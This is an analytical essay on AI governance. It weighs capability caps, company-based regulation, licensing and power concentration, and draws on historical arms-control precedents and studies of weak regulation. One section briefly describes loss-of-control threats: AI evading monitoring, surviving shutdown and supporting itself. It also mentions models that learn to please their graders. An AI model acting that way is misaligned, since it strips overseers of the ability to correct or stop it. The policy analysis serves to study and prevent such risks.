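A cap need not cover all AI. SB 53 applies only to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A cap with the same definition would exempt a large weather-forecasting model. Companies would have an incentive to describe general systems as specialised, and inspectors would have to test those descriptions, but it should be fairly easy to detect that a supposed weather model can also write software.

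Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than individual models. Under their entity-based approach, a developer above the $1 billion spending threshold would have duties covering all its relevant work. Those duties would apply regardless of which of its models crossed a computing threshold, or whether the danger came from a finished model, a new training method or poor security. A start-up that trained one efficient model cheaply would stay outside the rules.

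A rule based on research spending, rather than on revenue as in California's SB 53, has the advantage of fully covering well-funded developers that sell nothing. A laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors and have no sales because it intends to build superintelligence before it releases a product. Under SB 53, it would become a frontier developer once it began a large enough training run. But without $500 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a safety plan or send the state summaries of the risk from internal use.

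Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach misses a different group, developers who catch up cheaply. A team with $50 million could download a strong open model and improve it, or train a small model on the answers of a large one, without coming near the threshold. The approach does suit the largest developers, which for now do the most advanced work.

It also regulates how companies behave without limiting how capable their AI may become. A government could combine it with a cap on how much computing each covered company may use to make AI more capable, much as Lifland and co-authors have proposed. An inspector would then check one total for the whole company. The company could still use better methods to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the cap would slow progress without setting a maximum level of capability.

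### Who holds the licences?

If governments agreed to cap AI capability at the level of the best models of December 2026, and the cap held for ten years, it would help most against active loss of control. A system has to be very capable to evade monitoring, survive a shutdown and support itself, and METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because those models were not yet capable enough. A cap would preserve that margin of safety, which no ban on weapons or surveillance can do.

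The cap would not fix misalignment. Companies could still train models that learned to please their graders, and those models would still write flawed code. But the models' abilities would stop growing while researchers looked for better ways to detect and correct such faults. Ten years may or may not be enough to find those methods. The best scientific argument against setting the cap very low is that researchers may need stronger models to study the faults that only stronger models have.

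Passive loss of control would continue almost unchanged, because officials could go on handing work to models that already exist.

A cap's effect on power concentration depends largely on whether it allows exceptions. Suppose twelve companies in a country can train leading models, and the government bans anything stronger but licenses three of them to continue under supervision. This might well reduce accidents, since officials can watch three companies more closely than twelve. But the three would have no new competitors, and everyone who wanted the strongest AI would have to buy it from them.

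The officials who granted the licences would gain power too. A president could threaten to withdraw a company's licence unless it gave the security service a model without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, it lost government business but could keep building and selling its models. A company that needed a licence to build at all would find it much harder to refuse. But the companies would employ most of the people who understood the technology, and could make themselves so useful to the government that it never enforced the licence conditions.

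An international monopoly would have the same problem on a larger scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the international body might seize power itself, or that a few states might take control of it and shut the others out. Countries that had given up their own advanced AI could do little to resist.

The safer design is a cap that has no licences to exceed it and also binds governments' own laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a uniform cap could keep many competitors close together near the limit, each tempted to cheat. That closeness would also protect against concentration of power, since no company or state would be far enough ahead to dominate the others. But the protection lasts only as long as inspectors can enter military data centres, which powerful governments will be least willing to open.

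## Do narrow limits lead to broader ones or take their place?

Powerful governments may refuse to let inspectors into their military data centres, so some defenders of use norms recommend that states first agree to forbid a few terrible uses of AI. Once states are used to keeping that agreement, they would extend it to the systems themselves. Critics expect the narrow agreement to take the place of the broader one.

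With other technologies, narrow limits have sometimes led to broader ones and sometimes taken their place. It is hard to tell which is more common, because nobody knows what states would have agreed to without the narrow rule. People also tend to remember the narrow limits that were followed by broader ones, which makes this outcome seem more common than it is.

### From using gas to owning it

Poison gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. But the Protocol still let states develop, make and store these weapons, and it didn't provide for inspections.

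Many states weakened even this rule as they joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, reserved the right to use gas against countries outside the Protocol and against any enemy that used it first. The ban therefore amounted to a promise between these states not to use gas first. They also still had reason to keep stockpiles for retaliation. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

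Italy had joined the Protocol but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Germany developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything the negotiators had known about, without breaking the Protocol. The main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, but fear of retaliation probably had at least as much to do with that as the law did.

Negotiators banned possession of biological weapons, which was easier to agree on, before possession of chemical weapons. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Three years later, the Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It also committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

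Those negotiations took two more decades. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s reminded governments why the talks mattered, and the end of the Cold War made Washington and Moscow more willing to accept inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, banned possession, set up an inspectorate and allowed no reservations to its main text. Its general purpose criterion covers even chemicals not yet invented. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

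The 1925 Geneva Protocol is probably the best example of a limit on use leading to broader limits. The later conventions banning biological and chemical weapons both refer back to it, and a state that has renounced using a weapon has less reason to pay for storing it. But each convention also depended on something the Protocol had not caused. Biological weapons had lost much of their military value, which fits the claim that states give up only what they can replace, and the chemical ban became possible only when the Cold War ended.

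### What such delays would mean for AI

The two bans on possession came 47 and 68 years after the ban on use. On the same schedule, a rule on AI use signed in 2026 would lead to limits on the systems themselves in 2073 and 2094.

Even a tenth of the shorter interval would be a long time. By then, better training methods could have made dangerous projects so small that inspectors would miss most of them, even if they could have found every one at the start.

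The world could also survive a long delay between treaties on poison gas. The attacks of the 1930s and 1980s were terrible, but they left in place the governments that negotiated the later treaties. A loss of control over AI, or a coup that nobody could reverse, might prevent any later treaty.

States have sometimes moved much faster. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. The ban covered only one use and, as critics of narrow limits would predict, refrigeration and other uses kept growing while plans for wider limits stalled. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase it out.

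The move from banning a use to limiting production took nine years. It was easier partly because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. An AI company told to stop building stronger general systems would have no comparable substitute to sell.

### A taboo alongside 70,000 warheads

The norm against using nuclear weapons grew stronger for decades while states built more of them. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how that norm became a taboo, a prohibition so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable.

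There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons in 1945, when about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Air forces had bombed whole cities during the Second World War, which suggested that the atomic bomb was just a larger bomb. But armies had also left most of their poison gas unused, and some of the scientists who built the bomb hoped the public would come to see it as they saw gas. The norm against using gas thus helped people imagine a norm against using nuclear weapons, decades before the gas norm led to a ban on owning gas.

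Several developments then set nuclear weapons apart. President Truman put the bombs under civilian control. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable effect. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, fear of radioactive fallout brought scientists, churches, students and housewives into a worldwide protest movement.

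The American government fought the taboo because it wanted armies to treat small nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", but by the end of the decade he and President Eisenhower had accepted that they could not. Tannenwald concludes that protesters, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons did much to create the taboo even though the world's strongest power opposed it. An objection from a powerful state therefore does not always decide the matter, which is encouraging for anyone disappointed by the 2026 conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

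But the taboo did not stop the arms race. The United States had about 1,200 warheads when Dulles complained and about 31,000 in 1967. The world total peaked at around 70,000 in 1986. It is now a little over 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia made cuts as the Cold War ended and afterward.

The norm may even have added to the build-up. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, notes that American leaders still wanted to deter attacks by threatening to use weapons that they increasingly thought nobody should use. As these threats became harder to believe, partly because of the norm, leaders sought more weapons and more elaborate plans to make them credible. A norm against use can therefore make a state want more capability if the state still wants others to fear that it will break the norm.

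The taboo on using nuclear weapons contributed to some broader limits. In the 1960s and 1970s it became part of several agreements, including one under which the United States accepted a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. Protests in the 1980s also helped bring the Reagan administration back to arms control talks. But the world still accumulated nuclear weapons throughout their first four decades.

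### What a taboo makes acceptable

A norm against one weapon can make other weapons look better by comparison. Tannenwald calls this a *permissive effect*. People sort weapons into categories such as "weapons of mass destruction" and "conventional weapons", and then pay less attention to the harm done by weapons in the acceptable category.

Her main example is the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons against Iraq. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". But the American-led coalition dropped about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs in 43 days. It also used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. The bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from disease and lack of food, clean water and medical care.

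Officials argued that the coalition could now do equivalent damage without nuclear weapons, and so avoid the moral burden of using them. They did not usually argue that the weapons were too destructive to use.

The claim is that people questioned the bombing less because it did not involve nuclear weapons, which is plausible but hard to test. This does not show that the taboo caused the bombing, since the coalition might have chosen the same targets if nobody had ever objected to nuclear weapons.

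Limits on military AI could easily have a similar effect. If states banned weapons that pick their own targets, an army could present its own system as the responsible alternative because an officer approves each target, even if the system proposes a thousand targets a day and the officer approves each with a tap on a screen. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons could likewise make it seem more acceptable for AI to draft all of the president's options.

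Campaigners can reduce this risk by basing the limit on the harm they want to prevent instead of one way of causing it. For example, a rule that a person must have enough time and information to reject each target would cover both the autonomous weapon and the screen. But this broader rule would be harder to enforce.

### Is the taboo as solid as it looks?

Researchers disagree about how much moral restraint people feel about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the recent evidence, much of it from experiments in which members of the public judge an imaginary attack.

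In an early experiment, Americans considered a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda, and researchers found relatively little sign that a moral norm held them back. Later surveys in France, Britain and Israel gave similar results. People preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal, but accepted nuclear ones that worked better, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. Other researchers reran the al-Qaeda experiment with questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against killing civilians did restrain people significantly. In a Russian survey, respondents rejected even a demonstration nuclear explosion in an empty area.

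Members of the public do not make launch decisions, so these surveys are better evidence of the pressure on leaders than of leaders' own views. Goddard and Larkin also object that many studies treat a norm as a fixed barrier and measure its strength. They think it is better to see a norm as something people keep arguing about, and the arguments can change what it forbids.

They give the example of accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons. A standard American long-range missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead that lands within roughly 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. By one estimate, an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons.

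Given these numbers, the newer weapons may start to look acceptable to someone who objects to nuclear weapons because they kill civilians indiscriminately, though not to someone who thinks any nuclear explosion is unthinkable. Campaigners for a total ban often argue that nuclear weapons kill indiscriminately, and Goddard and Larkin warn that supporters of precise weapons can exploit this argument. Those supporters can accept the campaigners' principle and say that their weapon satisfies it. The objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable has the same weakness.

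Taboos on using a weapon can survive challenges, but anyone who hopes to build on them has to allow for the effort of maintaining them. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which would have caused less blast and more radiation than other warheads, after protesters argued that it would make nuclear war easier to start. That decision took a large public campaign, at a time when activists might otherwise have been campaigning for smaller arsenals.

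### The tests that went underground

The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing provides evidence for both sides. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they spread fallout most widely. States had never before banned the testing of a weapon, and public fear of fallout was a major reason they did.

The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. To win support for the ban from his military chiefs and the Senate, President Kennedy promised an energetic programme of underground testing. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

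Protest faded soon afterwards, and historians disagree about why. Paul Boyer argued in 1984 that the treaty had given Americans an illusion of reduced danger, though he listed other causes too, including the Vietnam War. Tannenwald mentions only that activists turned to Vietnam. The British movement also shrank after 1963, although Britain sent no troops to Vietnam, which suggests the war was not the whole explanation. If Boyer is right, the treaty dealt with fallout, which people could detect in their children's milk, and made it easier to ignore the warheads.

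Five years later, states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Supporters of step-by-step agreements often present the test ban as a foundation for that treaty, because the superpowers had shown that they could negotiate and keep a bargain, and diplomats had gained experience.

But a shared cause could explain both treaties. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the test ban was part of a wider settlement under which West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons. On that view, the superpowers had wanted to keep the bomb from other countries all along, and the first treaty was an early sign of that interest rather than the reason for the second. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a related argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower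 could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of the weapons.

Even on the favourable account, the 1963 test ban led to a treaty that mostly restricted countries without the bomb. The test ban also declared the aim of ending all nuclear tests, but states did not adopt a treaty to do that until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

### A weak rule can let developers relax

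Narrow rules can also replace precautions that companies would otherwise have taken. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical game between two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as hospital software.

The game has a fixed order:

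1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, and the product goes on sale.

Customers pay more for a safer product, but each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. Either firm can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, the profits are:

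developer's profit = (developer's share × final safety) − (developer's safety)²

specialist's profit = (specialist's share × final safety) − (safety the specialist adds)²

If the firms split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, and the final product has a safety level of 0.50. Contributing more would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.40. This lowers the product's final safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer can spend nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist must bring the product up to 0.40 by itself or give up the business. The specialist still makes a small profit at 0.40, so it does only what the rule requires.

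| Rule | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an even split, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one above 0.50 makes it safer but leaves the specialist with no profit. Requiring the developer to supply at least 0.25 would prevent the harm from the 0.40 rule and leave no one worse off than having no rule.

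In another case from Laufer and colleagues, the rule changes how the firms split the revenue, and a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire however the firms share the revenue, unless one firm takes all of it. Rules on both firms can do much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more because each can rely on the other to do its part.

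This result comes from a game-theoretic model, and no one has shown that a real AI developer behaved this way. Real developers sell to many customers, including some that no rule covers, and may worry about their reputation. The game also treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. But a specialist can do little about a misaligned AI model, so a developer that put less effort into safety might leave a gap that nobody downstream could fill.

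The result also applies only to rules that require a product to be safe enough for a particular use, such as an inspection requirement for hospital software. A ban on autonomous weapons does not require a specialist to make up for a developer's carelessness, so it would not backfire for this reason.

### When people can choose something easier

Voters may also support a costly policy less when someone offers them a cheap one. Three behavioural researchers tested this in 2019. The costly policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in the first experiments. The cheap one was a *nudge* (a small change in how a choice is presented) that signed households up for renewable energy unless they opted out.

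In the first experiment, some of the 201 participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Only 55% of the second group chose the tax, alone or with the nudge, compared with 70% of the first group. Some later experiments instead varied whether the question about the nudge came before or after the one about the tax.

| Participants in the experiment | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge alongside or first | Statistically significant? |
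|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 800 (tax described mildly) | 72% | 63% | No |
| 800 (same experiment, costs stressed) | 46% | 38% | No |
| 802 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 1,208 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 757 | 70% | 60% | No |

The experiment in the second row directly repeated the first with twice as many people, but the effect shrank by almost half and could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined all the climate results, however, they found a clear but modest effect (0.30 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37).

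They also checked whether people disliked adopting two policies at once. When they replaced the green nudge with one about retirement savings, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. People seemed to treat the easy policy as a substitute for the hard one only when both addressed the same problem.

The participants in these experiments made quick, hypothetical choices, and none was asked to choose between a ban on autonomous weapons and a cap on AI capability. A minister who has spent two years negotiating a treaty may think differently. Still, the results make it more believable that a narrow ban could reduce support for a broader limit, an idea that had been mostly a guess about politics.

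The last experiment also found a remedy. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would do about total emissions, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge barely changed. Campaigners for a ban on a particular use of AI could likewise say plainly which dangers it would leave in place. The steady support for the nudge may reassure those who fear that this would make the ban sound pointless.

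### What helps a narrow rule grow

A lasting institution makes the next step easier, because somebody already has the job of proposing it. The United Nations' disarmament committee in Geneva, whose name and membership changed several times, negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions that banned possession of biological and chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 created no such body, which may be one reason so little happened for decades afterward.

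The EU's AI Act is a much faster example. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 mostly sorted AI systems by their use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added duties for the developers of general-purpose models before adopting the law in 2024. The law still didn't cap capability, but the people, the draft and the procedure were already in place when attention turned to general-purpose AI.

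A narrow agreement is also more likely to lead to a broader one if it names the larger problem and obliges its members to keep negotiating on it. The Biological Weapons Convention did this for chemical weapons, and its members eventually kept the promise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar promise about nuclear disarmament, but the five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons more than half a century later. A commitment to negotiate gives other states grounds to complain, but it cannot make a powerful state give up a weapon it wants.

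One reason not to start with narrow limits is that the chance to agree on broad ones may be brief. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Such a plan would normally have seemed naive, and the chance passed as the Cold War set in. A serious AI accident might create a similar opening. If diplomats had only a ban on autonomous weapons ready, they might use the opening to agree on that and find a year later that nobody wanted to discuss other limits.

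Governments could prepare for this without giving up on narrow rules. The experts drafting a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva have a mandate that covers only weapons, so they cannot write a limit on general-purpose AI. But the states that sent them could set up a separate standing body for the wider risks, with its own scientists and a duty to keep a draft agreement up to date. The body would need no powers over laboratories at first, so governments that would refuse a limit today might still agree to the body.
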